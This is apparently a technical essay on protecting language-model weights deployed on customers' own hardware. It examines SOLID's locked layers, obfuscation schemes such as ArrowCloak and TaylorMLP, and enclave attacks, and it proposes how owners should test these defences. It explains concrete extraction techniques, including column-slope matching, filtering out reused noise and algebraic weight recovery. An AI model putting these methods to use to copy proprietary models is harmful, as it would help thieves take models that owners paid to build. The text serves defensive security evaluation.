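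Whether five queries a second is realistic depends on the hardware and the attack. Generating 700-token answers at that rate means producing 3,500 tokens a second, which calls for a server. An attacker who wants only the vectors leaving a few locked bottom layers can pass each note through those layers and stop, which takes much less computation. A slow enclave could reduce the rate, so the owner should measure it on the machines customers use.

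Shafran and colleagues' arithmetic leads to a different conclusion when the attacker owns the device running the model. An attack with 20 million synthetic queries isn't worth the money at almost any API price, but at five queries a second it takes 46 days on a machine the attacker already has. An attacker with no suitable data can compensate by sending more queries. Defences that depend on making queries expensive therefore offer very little protection to a model on such a device.

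The owner could program the enclave to stop after a fixed number of queries. The cap would have to leave room for normal work. A hospital that processes 5,000 notes a day needs about 1.8 million queries over a twelve-month licence, while a machine running at full speed all year could answer about 158 million. The cap would stop the attack that needs 20 million queries, but not one that needs 10,000. The enclave would also have to keep its count through restarts and reinstallation, since the customer controls the machine.

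Without a cap, the entry for the hospital model might read:

The competitor can send its licensed copy five queries a second for twelve months, about 158 million in total. It pays no fee per query, and the owner sees none of the queries. The protection fails if an attack within this budget has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing a surrogate that scores 67.

The owner can't test 158 million queries against every design, but can run the strongest known attack at several budgets, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and see whether the surrogate is still improving at the largest. If it is, the owner should not treat the last score as the attacker's limit, because more queries could improve the surrogate further.

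## Worked case: hiding the first layers of a language model

The hospital model with its few locked layers follows the SOLID design. The SOLID paper reports that locking two of a large model's 80 layers protects it from copying about as well as locking all 80. If that held against the competitor with a licensed copy, the owner could release nearly the whole model at little risk.

The design has had several names. The workshop paper *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang et al., 2024) called it EX-Priv. That October, *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) called it SCARA and extended the tests to models of up to 70 billion weights. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, a version listed at the ICLR 2025 conference, argued more broadly for running closed models on customers' own machines. The figures below come from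 the October 2025 revision, which introduced the name SOLID and was published at the EMNLP conference that November.

### The design and its assumed attacker

Customers lose little accuracy when SOLID locks the first layers in secure hardware and leaves them the rest to fine-tune. After fine-tuning on medical data, Llama2-70B answered 62.73% of medical exam questions correctly with its first two layers locked and 63.40% with nothing locked, compared with 53.68% before fine-tuning. Locking more layers can make fine-tuning less effective. On school mathematics, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B scored 28.96% with one layer locked but 21.76% with five, barely better than the 20.24% it scored before fine-tuning.

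The attacker in the experiments knows the model's architecture, has all the released weights and can see the vectors leaving the locked layers. The attacker fills the locked layers with random numbers and then trains them in one of three ways:

- FT-all trains the whole model, including the released layers, on a set of questions and answers.
- FT-closed uses the same data but trains only the replacements for the locked layers.
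- SEM trains the replacements to reproduce the vectors that the real locked layers put out.

The standard attack set has 51,000 examples. Half are general instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and half are practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Huang and colleagues compare SOLID with three other arrangements. DarkneTZ, adapted from earlier work on small models, hides only the last layer. SAP releases the first six layers and hides the rest. The variant tested here, SAP-DP, also adds random noise to the model's scores. In the fully hidden arrangement, the attacker knows the architecture but has none of the weights, so they have to train the whole model from random initial weights.

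### The distillation ratio and the difficulty score

The main measure is the distillation ratio, the surrogate's score divided by the target's. Both scores count correct answers, so the ratio measures accuracy and not fidelity. If R(I) is the ratio for a set I of hidden layers, the design problem is to find the smallest I for which

R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) × R(all layers)

where ε is a tolerance that the owner chooses. In words, an attacker facing the partly open model should do hardly any better than one facing a fully hidden model.

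Running a full attack on every possible set of layers would take too long, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty. It fills the candidate layers with random numbers and measures the model's average error, or loss, on the attack data before any training. A high loss is supposed to predict a poor surrogate, and on four of the models it did. The correlations between the loss and the final ratio ranged from −0.92 to −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. On OPT-350M, a small model with 350 million weights, the correlation was only −0.33, and hiding the middle layers gave the best protection.

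These are the average ratios under FT-all. A lower figure means a worse surrogate and, on the paper's reading, a safer model.

| Hidden part | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First one or two layers (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All but the first six layers (SAP-DP) | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Every layer | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
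| Last layer only (DarkneTZ) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |

The other two training methods gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B. With the first two layers hidden, the ratio was 22.6% for FT-closed and 22.4% for SEM.

The paper's main results table lists SOLID as hiding 2.5% of Llama2-70B's weights, but its text gives 1.25%. The table is right, since SOLID hides two of the model's 80 layers. The 1.25% figure is for DarkneTZ, which hides one layer.

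SOLID is also meant only to prevent copying. In a test of whether an attacker could tell which texts were in Llama2-7B's training data, the attack scored 72.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50, and the best defence in the comparison lowered this to 58.0. A hospital worried about patient records in its training data would need a different protection.

### Two failed attacks

A ratio of 22% sounds as if the thief got away with about a fifth of the model. The raw scores for Llama2-70B show that the thief got nothing:

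| Test | Guessing | Target | First two layers hidden | Every layer hidden | Last two layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physics, two options | 50% | 80.69% | 50.49% | 50.82% | 79.05% |
| Winogrande, what a word refers to, two options | 50% | 74.74% | 51.22% | 51.07% | 72.93% |
| ARC-easy, school science, four options | 25% | 80.35% | 25.63% | 25.17% | 76.30% |
| MMLU, four options | 25% | 63.09% | 23.22% | 23.01% | 63.61% |
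| TriviaQA, written answers | 0% | 73.47% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 52.67% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, written answers | 0% | 53.15% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 27.75% |

The distillation ratio includes correct guesses, so the surrogate's 50.49% on PIQA becomes a ratio of 62.6%. Guessing on every multiple-choice test and scoring zero on the rest would give an average ratio of 23.0% on Llama2-70B, 25.7% on Llama2-7B, 23.3% on Mistral-7B and 23.2% on Phi-2. Every figure in the first three rows of the earlier table is within about one and a half points of these values. The attacks therefore closed practically none of the gap under the gap-closed formula, which measures improvement over guessing.

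Some surrogates' answers probably didn't depend on the questions. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, surrogates of both Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B scored exactly 37.83%, the score a model gets by always answering "no".

The attacks on SOLID and on full hiding both failed completely, so comparing their results does not show whether the two defenses are equally strong. SOLID may be as strong as full hiding, or it may fail against the first competent attack.

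The attack does work in other places, so the experiment isn't empty. When Huang and colleagues hid a single layer of Llama2-7B at different depths, the surrogate's average over all the tests rose steadily as the hidden layer moved towards the output:

| Hidden layer of Llama2-7B, counting from 0 | Surrogate's average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.82 |
| 16 | 18.97 |
| 20 | 26.22 |
| 24 | 35.42 |
| 30 | 44.36 |
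| All layers | 16.15 |
| None (the target itself) | 51.44 |

Guessing would average about 16.2. (The paper also converts these averages into ratios, but by a different method from the one in its main table, so the surrogate with a ratio of 25.3% in that table has 30.8% here.) For this attack, the early layers of Llama2-7B are much harder to replace than the late ones. This simple attack is enough to rule out DarkneTZ's arrangement for language models, because an owner who locks only the last layer hides very little.

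Part of the attack's success when late layers are hidden may come from the attack data rather than the target. With the last layer hidden, the Llama2-7B surrogate scored 110% of the target's result on MMLU. Copying the target can't explain a higher score, but the training data might, since half the examples were MMLU practice questions. With layer 16 hidden, the surrogate scored 43.17% on MMLU, close to the target's 45.83%, but zero on school mathematics. A control that trains a public model on the same questions, without the target, would show how much of the surrogate's performance was stolen from the target.

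Other runs hid only part of Llama2-7B's first layer, which has about 200 million weights. With about 160 million of them hidden, the surrogate scored 51.27% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of how a passage continues. With the whole layer hidden, it scored 25.74%, about what random guessing would score. This abrupt drop suggests that the attacker's training either succeeds or fails completely, with little in between. If so, a better starting point or training schedule could turn a total failure into a good copy.

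### What the transition-layer theorem leaves open

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for hiding the early layers. They prove a theorem about a simplified transformer in which each layer does only this:

φ(X) = X + A · X

X has one row of numbers for each token. A is a table of attention weights computed from X, and each of its rows adds up to one. Multiplying X by A gives each token a weighted average of all the rows, and the layer adds that average to the token's original row.

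Now suppose the network has infinitely many layers and the owner hides the one at a fraction α of the way up. The theorem says that there is a threshold

α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how large the attention parameters may be. If the hidden layer lies below the threshold, then for almost any weights the attacker puts in its place, all the rows of the final output become identical after rescaling. The model can no longer tell one token from another, so it is useless. If the hidden layer lies above the threshold, there are networks in which this collapse does not happen, whatever the attacker puts there. The threshold is the "transition layer". If β were 0.5, α* would be about 0.42, or roughly the thirteenth layer of 32.

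Unlike the simplified transformer in the theorem, real transformers have a limited number of layers and include a feed-forward step, which holds about two-thirds of the weights in a Llama2-7B layer. The theorem also doesn't cover training, how many queries an attacker needs, or how close the replacement has to be before the model works again.

A more basic difficulty is that the collapse the theorem attributes to the attacker's errors also happens in the owner's intact model. Suppose a network has two tokens with values 3 and 1, which attend equally to themselves and each other. Each layer adds their average to both values, so the first layer turns 3 and 1 into 5 and 3, and the next two give 9 and 7, then 17 and 15. The difference stays at 2 while the average doubles at every layer, so after rescaling the two tokens become indistinguishable.

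The proof also has a gap, because it assumes the attention table's eigenvectors (directions the table only stretches or shrinks) are at right angles to one another. Symmetric tables have this property, but attention tables usually aren't symmetric, since one word can attend strongly to another that attends only weakly to it.

The case for hiding early layers therefore rests on the experiments, where the transition varies a lot from model to model. The paper puts it at the fourteenth layer in Llama2-7B, the twenty-fourth in Mistral-7B, and within the first pair of layers in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. Hiding the second pair of Phi-2's layers instead of the first raised the surrogate's average score from 17.21 to 32.99, compared with 59.02 for the target. Without testing a new model, its owner can't assume that hiding the first few layers will protect it.

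### Would an attacker start from random weights?

All three attacks start the hidden layers from random numbers, and this assumption affects the result more than any other. It is unrealistic when the whole model is hidden, because the attacker then tries to train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on three passes through 51,000 examples. That is at most 78 million tokens in total, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. No competitor would attempt this, so its failure is not a useful baseline.

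A real attacker facing a fully hidden model would download a public one. According to the paper's own scores, averaged in the same way, an unmodified Llama2-7B reaches about 82% of Llama2-70B's performance, without the attacker sending a single query. That is more than the 77.9% that the paper counts as a failure of DarkneTZ. However, the gap is much larger for some skills than the average suggests. On school mathematics, the smaller model scores only 20.24%, against 53.15% for the larger one. An attacker might still steal the larger model for the skills where the gap is this large.

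The assumption is easier to defend for the locked layers, at least when the owner has trained the whole model privately and nobody has published anything like it. Even then, an attacker could try filling the locked positions with copies of a neighbouring released layer. But the hospital model was built on a public base, and Jagielski and colleagues already listed the public model a target was trained from among the things an attacker may have. The obvious attack is to replace the locked layers with the first two layers of the public base.

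If the owner froze those layers during fine-tuning, the attacker immediately has the complete model. If fine-tuning changed them slightly, the spliced model may already work fairly well and need only a little further training. The experiments with SOLID don't test either case, though they could have, because Meta published both the chat version of Llama2-70B, which served as the target, and the base model it was fine-tuned from.

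The difficulty score has the same limitation. It is a good measure of the damage done by putting random numbers in the hidden layers, but it doesn't measure how well an attacker could do by filling the gap with related layers. For Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden, the score was 11.11. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.4, so random numbers in the first layer make the model worse than uniform guessing.

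The training settings may also have weakened the attacks. FT-all and FT-closed used a learning rate of 0.00002, which controls how much each update changes the weights. That rate is typical for adjusting a model that already works, but layers that start from random numbers need to change much more. The 70-billion-weight model also got only about 1,200 updates from the 51,000 examples. SEM used a rate seven and a half times as high and failed too, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

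### Is 500,000 examples a lot?

Huang and colleagues tested whether more data would help. On Llama2-7B with the first layer hidden, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio from 25.3% to 25.8%. With only the last layer hidden, it rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that a larger dataset can't easily break SOLID.

The competitor in the hospital threat model could run 500,000 queries on its licensed copy in a little over a day, which is about 0.3% of what the copy could answer in a year. The flat result is also hard to extrapolate. More data helped where training was already working, but where training had failed, the surrogate did no better than guessing even with ten times as much of the same data. The experiment can't show whether the obstacle was the amount of data or the method.

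A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation if the attacker has the vectors. Each token that passes through Llama2-7B's first layer yields 4,096 numbers, so 51,000 examples of 512 tokens would yield about 107 billion, or roughly 500 for every unknown weight in the layer. The equations for those weights aren't linear, so the attacker can't simply solve them as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. But an adaptive attacker could choose inputs that make the equations easier to solve. With a single token as input, for instance, attention has no other tokens to mix in, and the attacker can study the rest of the layer on its own. The scaling test used FT-all, which trains on answers, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who makes full use of the vectors.

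### What later research adds

Nobody appears to have published a replication of SOLID, a direct attack on it, or reviews and replies about it. The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that the design is strong, because it became a conference paper only in late 2025 and has no known commercial users.

Related designs that disguise the weights have attracted more attention. Saini and colleagues attacked disguised weights with algebra, but their method cannot be applied directly to layers that never leave the enclave. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) also attacks disguised weights. Its procedure would have been useful for SOLID because it compares the result of each stage of the attack with the true weights, so a reader can see whether the attack worked before looking at the surrogate's benchmark scores. The paper proposes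 a defence too, but claims resistance only to the attack it tested.

Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend the same restraint for safeguards meant to keep users from removing a published model's safety training. They found that evaluations can easily make such safeguards look more durable than they are, and advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. For SOLID, such a claim would be that hiding the first layers defeats an attacker who starts those layers from random numbers, uses one of these three training methods and, for FT-all on Llama2-7B, has at most 500,000 examples.

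### The run that would settle more

The least demanding useful test requires no training. An evaluator would replace the first layer of the chat version of Llama2-7B with the first layer of the base version, then rerun the same benchmarks. If the modified model scored close to the original's average of 51.44, locking that layer would give almost no protection to any owner who starts from a public base model and fine-tunes it about as much as Meta did. If it scored near 16, the random initialization would look much less like a flaw in the experiment.

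An owner would then repeat the test on the product. For the hospital model, one attacker gets the released layers, the public base's versions of the locked ones, and as many vectors as the budget allows. A second attacker gets no released layers and fine-tunes the public base on the target's answers. Both should have good training settings. The evaluator can check these by adding some noise to the locked layers' true weights and seeing whether training repairs them.

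The target scores 70 on clinical coding, and an attack succeeds if the copy reaches 67. If the first attacker reached 68 and the second only 62, SOLID would have failed, because the released layers and the vectors would have enabled the first attacker to succeed. If both stayed at 62 as the evaluator raised the budget from 50,000 queries to several million, the owner would have some reason to believe that two locked layers protect this model as well as 80 would. If both reached 68, locking layers would not prevent theft, since an attacker could copy the model well enough from its answers alone.

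## Testing protections for weights on the user's own device

SOLID keeps its locked layers inside the secure enclave, where they run slowly. If the model's owner instead disguises all the weights and keeps only the key in the enclave, the device's graphics chip can do nearly all the arithmetic. The model then stays secret only as long as nobody can recover the original weights without the key.

### A disguise that is cheap to undo

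Let X be the table of numbers entering a layer and W the layer's secret weights. The enclave gives the graphics chip a disguised table, O(W). The chip multiplies X by it and returns the result, and the enclave applies a recovery step, R. Users get the right answers only if

R(X · O(W)) = XW

for every X.

The enclave can disguise W very strongly by adding a table of fresh random numbers, N. The chip returns XW + XN, and the enclave subtracts XN. But computing XN takes as much work as computing XW, so the enclave might as well have done the original multiplication itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* uses this example to explain why practical disguises are weaker. If X has m rows and W has n rows and n columns, computing XW takes about m × n² multiplications, while a useful recovery step can take only a small multiple of m × n.

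Four kinds of disguise need that little computation. The enclave can shuffle the columns of W, multiply each column by a secret number, change a small fraction of the entries, or add a table built from a few secret directions. Each saves computation by changing W in a regular way, which an attacker can look for. Li and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that such disguises need little computation but give a weaker guarantee than encryption with a one-time pad, a random key that is never reused.

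### Why shuffled columns are easy to recognise

Suppose a company fine-tunes a tiny public model and disguises the result by shuffling and rescaling its columns. The slope of a column is its second number divided by its first.

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | (1, 2), slope 2.00 | (3, 1), slope 0.33 | (2, −2), slope −1.00 |
| Private model | (1.1, 2), slope 1.82 | (3, 1.2), slope 0.40 | (2, −1.9), slope −0.95 |
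| Disguised copy on the device | (4, −3.8), slope −0.95 | (3.3, 6), slope 1.82 | (1.5, 0.6), slope 0.40 |

The disguise moved the private model's third column to the front and doubled it, tripled the original first column and halved the original second. For the input X = (1, 1), the chip returns 0.2, 9.3 and 2.1. The enclave divides these by 2, 3 and 0.5, restores the original column order and gets 3.1, 4.2 and 0.1, which is XW.

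Rescaling a column multiplies both of its numbers by the same factor, so its slope doesn't change. A thief who owns the device can therefore match its columns, with slopes of −0.95, 1.82 and 0.40, to the public model's, with slopes of 2.00, 0.33 and −1.00. The lengths of the public columns then give a good estimate of the secret multipliers. The thief recovers the private slope of 1.82, which differs from the public 2.00 because of the training the company paid for.

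Columns in real models are much longer than in this example. Each column in BERT-base has at least 768 numbers, and unrelated columns of that length hardly ever point in similar directions, so the matches are far more reliable. An owner who trained the model from random weights and published nothing related to it would not have this problem.

### ArrowCloak

A 2025 conference paper, *Game of Arrows*, presented an attack based on this weakness, called ArrowMatch, and a defence against it, called ArrowCloak. Before shuffling, ArrowCloak replaces each column wᵢ with

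pᵢ · wᵢ + qᵢ · v

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret direction that all the columns of the table share. Adding v changes the slopes. In the designers' tests, ArrowMatch did little better than the black-box reference, the result an attacker gets without using the disguised weights.

The designers also gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. They wrote the problem of recovering the weights in a form that resembles Learning with Errors (LWE), the task of finding secret numbers from equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard and base encryption on it. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the argument fails. The designers needed to prove that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE, but they had only shown that the two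 problems look alike. A problem that resembles LWE may still be easy to solve. For example, if the equations leave out LWE's wrap-around arithmetic, ordinary least-squares fitting usually solves them.

The scheme itself leaks because it adds some multiple of the same vector v to every column in a table. One column reveals little, but all the columns are shifted along the same line, and this pattern stands out in the released table. Once an attacker accounts for the shift, the columns again resemble the public model's.

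Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the disguised weights and the exact public model from which the owner started, but sends no queries and has no task data. Their rebuilt versions of three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model, agreed with their targets on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. A rebuilt model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with its target on 98.35% of its output. Recovering BERT took 11.5 seconds. The copies of two image generators were less exact. In the examples shown, they drew the right subject but differed in the details.

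The paper gives no black-box reference. An attacker with no queries, data or disguised weights could only guess, which scores about 50% on the sentiment task used for BERT and GPT-2. In one control run, the researchers gave the attack a GPT-2 model trained independently of the target. The attack matched 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt classifier scored 51.83%, close to guessing. With the right public model, the classifier scored 91.06%. The attack therefore depends on identifying the public model. Keeping the name secret would not have helped much here, because the columns matched clearly for the right candidate and hardly at all for the wrong one, so an attacker could have identified the right model by testing candidates.

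An owner could try to repair ArrowCloak by using several mask directions instead of one. The table below shows the results on BERT. The last column compares the arithmetic the enclave needs for its corrections with what it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Rebuilt model's agreement with the target | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
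| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The repair stops this attack only at the point where the graphics chip no longer saves any work.

### Breaking the whole family

In September 2026 a second attack, Collapse, broke ArrowCloak along with four other published schemes. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, which introduced it, first proves that every affordable combination of the four cheap disguises fits one formula:

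O(W) = (W + S + L) · D · Π

S changes a few entries, L adds a few secret directions, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. Applying more disguises of these kinds gives another case of the same formula. None of the four mixes the original columns enough to hide their directions.

The attacker in this paper controls the device but follows the rules of the protocol. They record everything that passes between the enclave and the chip, know the public model, and have at most 1% of the task's labelled training data, or about 670 sentences for the sentiment task. The targets were BERT, an image model and two Qwen language models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. These are the average accuracies over ten combinations of model and task:

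| What the attacker starts from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The disguised weights as they are, under ArrowCloak | 40.97% |
| The public model, fine-tuned on the 1% of data (black-box reference) | 62.51% |
| Weights recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Weights recovered from all four disguises combined | 89.97% |
| The true weights (white-box reference) | 91.11% |

The attack on ArrowCloak closed 97% of the gap, measured from the black-box reference. In the first row, an attacker who trains directly on the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them, so a careless evaluator who tried only that attack could have passed the scheme.

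Some of these schemes change their keys regularly so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the weights under one disguise. This can backfire against Collapse, because each new key gives the attacker another disguised view of the same weights, and comparing the views reveals more than any one of them.

The black-box reference may also be too low. On the sentiment task, the smaller Qwen model scored 51.17% after training on the attacker's data, hardly better than guessing. Better training settings might have raised that score, in which case less of the gap would be due to the attack. The reference also depends on the query budget, so an owner should recalculate it for the budget in the threat model instead of copying it from a paper. ArrowCloak still failed to protect the models, since the surrogates came within three points of the white-box reference in every test.

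### A new defence and an old attack

The same paper proposes a stronger disguise that mixes pairs of columns and pairs of rows before the table is released. A prototype ran about as fast as ArrowCloak. Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy against this disguise, roughly equal to the black-box reference.

The researchers say they ran Collapse unchanged, with the settings they had used on the older schemes. They do not claim that the new disguise is secure in general, and they leave attacks designed for it to future work. Their caution is sensible because ArrowCloak had looked just as good against ArrowMatch, an attack that predated it.

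The average also makes the defence look stronger than it is. In the nine tests, the surrogate's accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the black-box reference. On the image task, the attack scored 53.40%, compared with 68.44% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights. A thief who noticed this would ignore them too. On sentiment with the smaller Qwen model, the attack scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the reference. If the attacker keeps the better of the two surrogates in each test, the average rises to 65.6%, about three points above the reference. Each result comes from a single run or close to it, so the gap may be chance, but it could also be a small leak that an adapted attack would widen.

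### Noise that the enclave reuses

Some schemes also hide the data that the enclave sends to the chip. In TransLinkGuard, one of the five that Collapse broke, the enclave adds random noise m to the data before shuffling it, and later subtracts the noise's effect, mW. If the noise is fresh each time, computing mW requires a full multiplication by the weights W. Saini and colleagues timed this on LLaMA-3 8B, a public model that stood in for a private one, and the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. When the enclave instead stores ten noise vectors with their effects and mixes them in random proportions, the first token takes 3.61 seconds.

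In February 2026, researchers showed that this shortcut of making noise by mixing ten vectors is insecure. The noise can vary in only ten independent directions, whereas the data in that part of the model has 14,336 numbers. With slightly more than ten samples, an attacker can learn all ten directions and filter out the noise, which exposes the secret shuffle. Researchers used the same principle to find the width of OpenAI's models.

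This attacker needs no public model or task data, but recording alone is not enough. They control everything outside the enclave and send it inputs they choose. Recovering one layer's shuffle took 14,346 queries and about six minutes for the 8-billion-weight model, and 53,258 queries and about 100 minutes for a 405-billion-weight model. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on school mathematics, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Saini and colleagues report no black-box reference score, but an exact copy closes the whole gap to the original whatever that score would be.

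The researchers tested a simulation of the protocol. Their result applies to products that store noise in this way, which they argue any fast version would have to do. Storing more noise vectors lengthens the attack only in proportion to the number stored, and an enclave with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most about 56 per layer of this model.

The same shortcut undermines a second safeguard. Two other schemes, Soter and TSQP, mix test questions with known answers into the data to catch a device owner who tampers with the chip's results. If the enclave builds the tests from ten stored examples, the owner can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

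### TaylorMLP and security as a game

TaylorMLP, published in 2024, does not use an enclave. It replaces the weights in a language model's feed-forward layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. Customers can run the released model on any machine, but it runs up to eight times more slowly than the original. The slowdown is meant to discourage large-scale misuse.

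Each secret weight w appears in several published coefficients of the form

w · f⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of a publicly known function and s is a second secret number. The release thus contains several equations for two unknowns, and w cancels when one coefficient is divided by another. Yang and colleagues used only the released file, with no queries, data or public starting model. On six models with up to 13 billion weights, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22. They give no black-box reference, because they compared the weights directly with the originals.

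TaylorMLP's designers had tested its accuracy and speed but never defined what an attacker would have to do to break it. Yang and colleagues borrow a method from cryptography and define security as a game with fixed rules. The owner trains weights W and publishes a protected release, W′. An attacker with limited computing power then tries to meet a winning condition. The scheme is secure if no such attacker wins more than a negligible share of the time, or, where guessing is possible, does noticeably better than a guesser. They propose three winning conditions:

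- Weight recovery: the attacker outputs weights that are nearly the same as W.
- Efficient inference: the attacker gets the released model's answers with less computation than the release requires.
- Indistinguishability: the attacker sees two models trained on the same data and a release made from one of them, and works out which one it was.

The researchers prove that a scheme secure in either of the last two games is also secure in the first. They had won the first game against TaylorMLP, so TaylorMLP fails all three.

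A proof of security in the first game would be of little use to most owners, because the game counts a thief who trains a good surrogate without recovering W as having failed. Yang and colleagues themselves call this definition too weak to model real attacks, and use it mainly to show that a scheme is insecure. The second game also leaves out realistic attacks. It limits the attacker to less computation than one run of the slow release, because an attacker with more could distil the release into a faster model, but a real thief has no such limit.

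The third game seems too strict. Its attacker can run both original models and the release on the same input. If the two originals answer differently, the release's answer shows which one it came from. No release that works properly could pass this test, unless the attacker lacked the resources for even a single run.

The Collapse paper defines a game closer to an owner's commercial worry. The attacker gets a fixed number of disguised views and labelled examples, and wins by building a surrogate whose accuracy is at most δ below the target's. The experiments use a δ of five percentage points. The hospital owner could use the same rule with a δ of three, so the attacker would need a score of at least 67 to win. As with the locked layers, the owner would also need to test a second attacker who has the same budget but not the disguised weights, because if that attacker also reaches 67, no disguise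 can prevent a win. Nobody has proved any of the schemes described here secure in a game of this kind.

Such a proof would cover every attack the rules allow, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks someone ran. The proof would still depend on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, on a correct link between the scheme's security and that problem, which ArrowCloak's argument lacked, and on software that does what the proof describes. Yang and colleagues therefore want designers to commission attacks as well. Mistakes matter more here than in an API because a developer can't recall a TaylorMLP file that customers have already downloaded.

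### Attacks on the enclave itself

All the attacks on disguised weights described above leave the enclave intact. The Collapse paper and the papers by Saini and colleagues and by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues all assume that the enclave works perfectly, and they exclude side channels. That is reasonable for testing a disguise, since a scheme that fails with a perfect enclave will also fail with a real one. Passing such a test is less reassuring, because weights can be stolen in other ways. The Collapse paper lists earlier attacks that obtained them by causing memory errors or by watching the traffic between a computer's processor and graphics chip.

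A 2025 attack called TEE.fail targets the enclave's memory. To protect terabytes of memory, large server enclaves use an encryption method that turns identical data into identical ciphertext, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. Someone who puts a device on the connection between processor and memory can record the ciphertext and see when a value recurs, which TEE.fail exploits. With disguised weights, the enclave holds only a small key, but a thief who obtains that key can unlock the entire model.

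An enclave can send its owner remote attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. According to the survey, this statement does not cover the machine's surroundings, and enclaves are not designed to withstand a physical attacker. Cloud companies make up for this by guarding their buildings. A model owner whose software runs in a customer's server room has to rely on the customer's guards, and in the hospital example the customer may be working with the thief.

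The Collapse paper also leaves out graphics chips with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, which make disguising the weights unnecessary. That is reasonable for a study of phones and cheap computers, but a model owner who sells to hospitals should at least compare the price of such a chip with the risk of relying on a disguise.

On phones, there may be another way to avoid disguising the weights. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) run the whole language model inside TrustZone, the enclave built into many mobile processors, and give it use of the phone's AI accelerator while it runs. On a small test board, the first token took on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer than without protection, depending on the model and task, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Attacks on disguised weights don't apply here, because the undisguised weights never leave the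 enclave. But TrustZone does not require encrypted memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on it.

For the hospital model, the owner's record of assumptions relies partly on an outside test of the enclave. If that test covered only software attacks, it doesn't show whether the enclave would resist a competitor who can open the machine. The owner would have to test the enclave against an attacker who attaches hardware to the memory connection, or find a way to keep the competitor from opening the machine unnoticed.

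## Judging whether a recovery experiment bears on real attackers

The owner of the hospital model has described its attackers in some detail and could compare them with the attacker in a published experiment, but many papers don't describe one. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 works on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction defined a threat model explicitly. They had to infer most of the others from the experiments. Some papers defined an attacker but ran no experiment that matched the definition.

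The reviewers sorted the attackers by what they know. An attacker may have data like the target's training set, other pictures of the same kinds of things, unrelated pictures, or no real pictures at all. The target may return labels, confidence scores, or explanations that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered. The surrogate may share the target's architecture or have a different one. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. A quarter of them had not been studied at all, while three had nearly ten papers each.

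The least studied attackers were those with different pictures of the same kinds of thing as those in the training set, although the reviewers think this may be the most practical case. The competitor in the hospital example is similar, since it has a partner's clinical notes but not the vendor's training set. The test problems were also narrow, as all but two of the papers used standard collections of tiny pictures of digits, clothes or everyday objects.

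Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that, before an experiment, researchers specify the attacker's data, the target's outputs, any knowledge the attacker has of the target's architecture, any public model the attacker starts from, and the query limit. Queries used to check the surrogate should count towards that limit. During the experiment, researchers should compare their attack with others that assume the same attacker, report both accuracy and fidelity, and remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. Afterwards, they should test the attack on a real service and against defences, and publish failures.

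Testing a recovery attack on a real service is the hardest of these recommendations to follow. The service may change during the test, its owner won't reveal enough for researchers to measure every result, and copying the model could end its trade secret protection.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883 as a rule for military ciphers, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Security engineers still follow it because design details tend to leak. For a partly open model, the principle means assuming an adaptive attacker, who knows which layers the owner has locked or how the owner has disguised the model.

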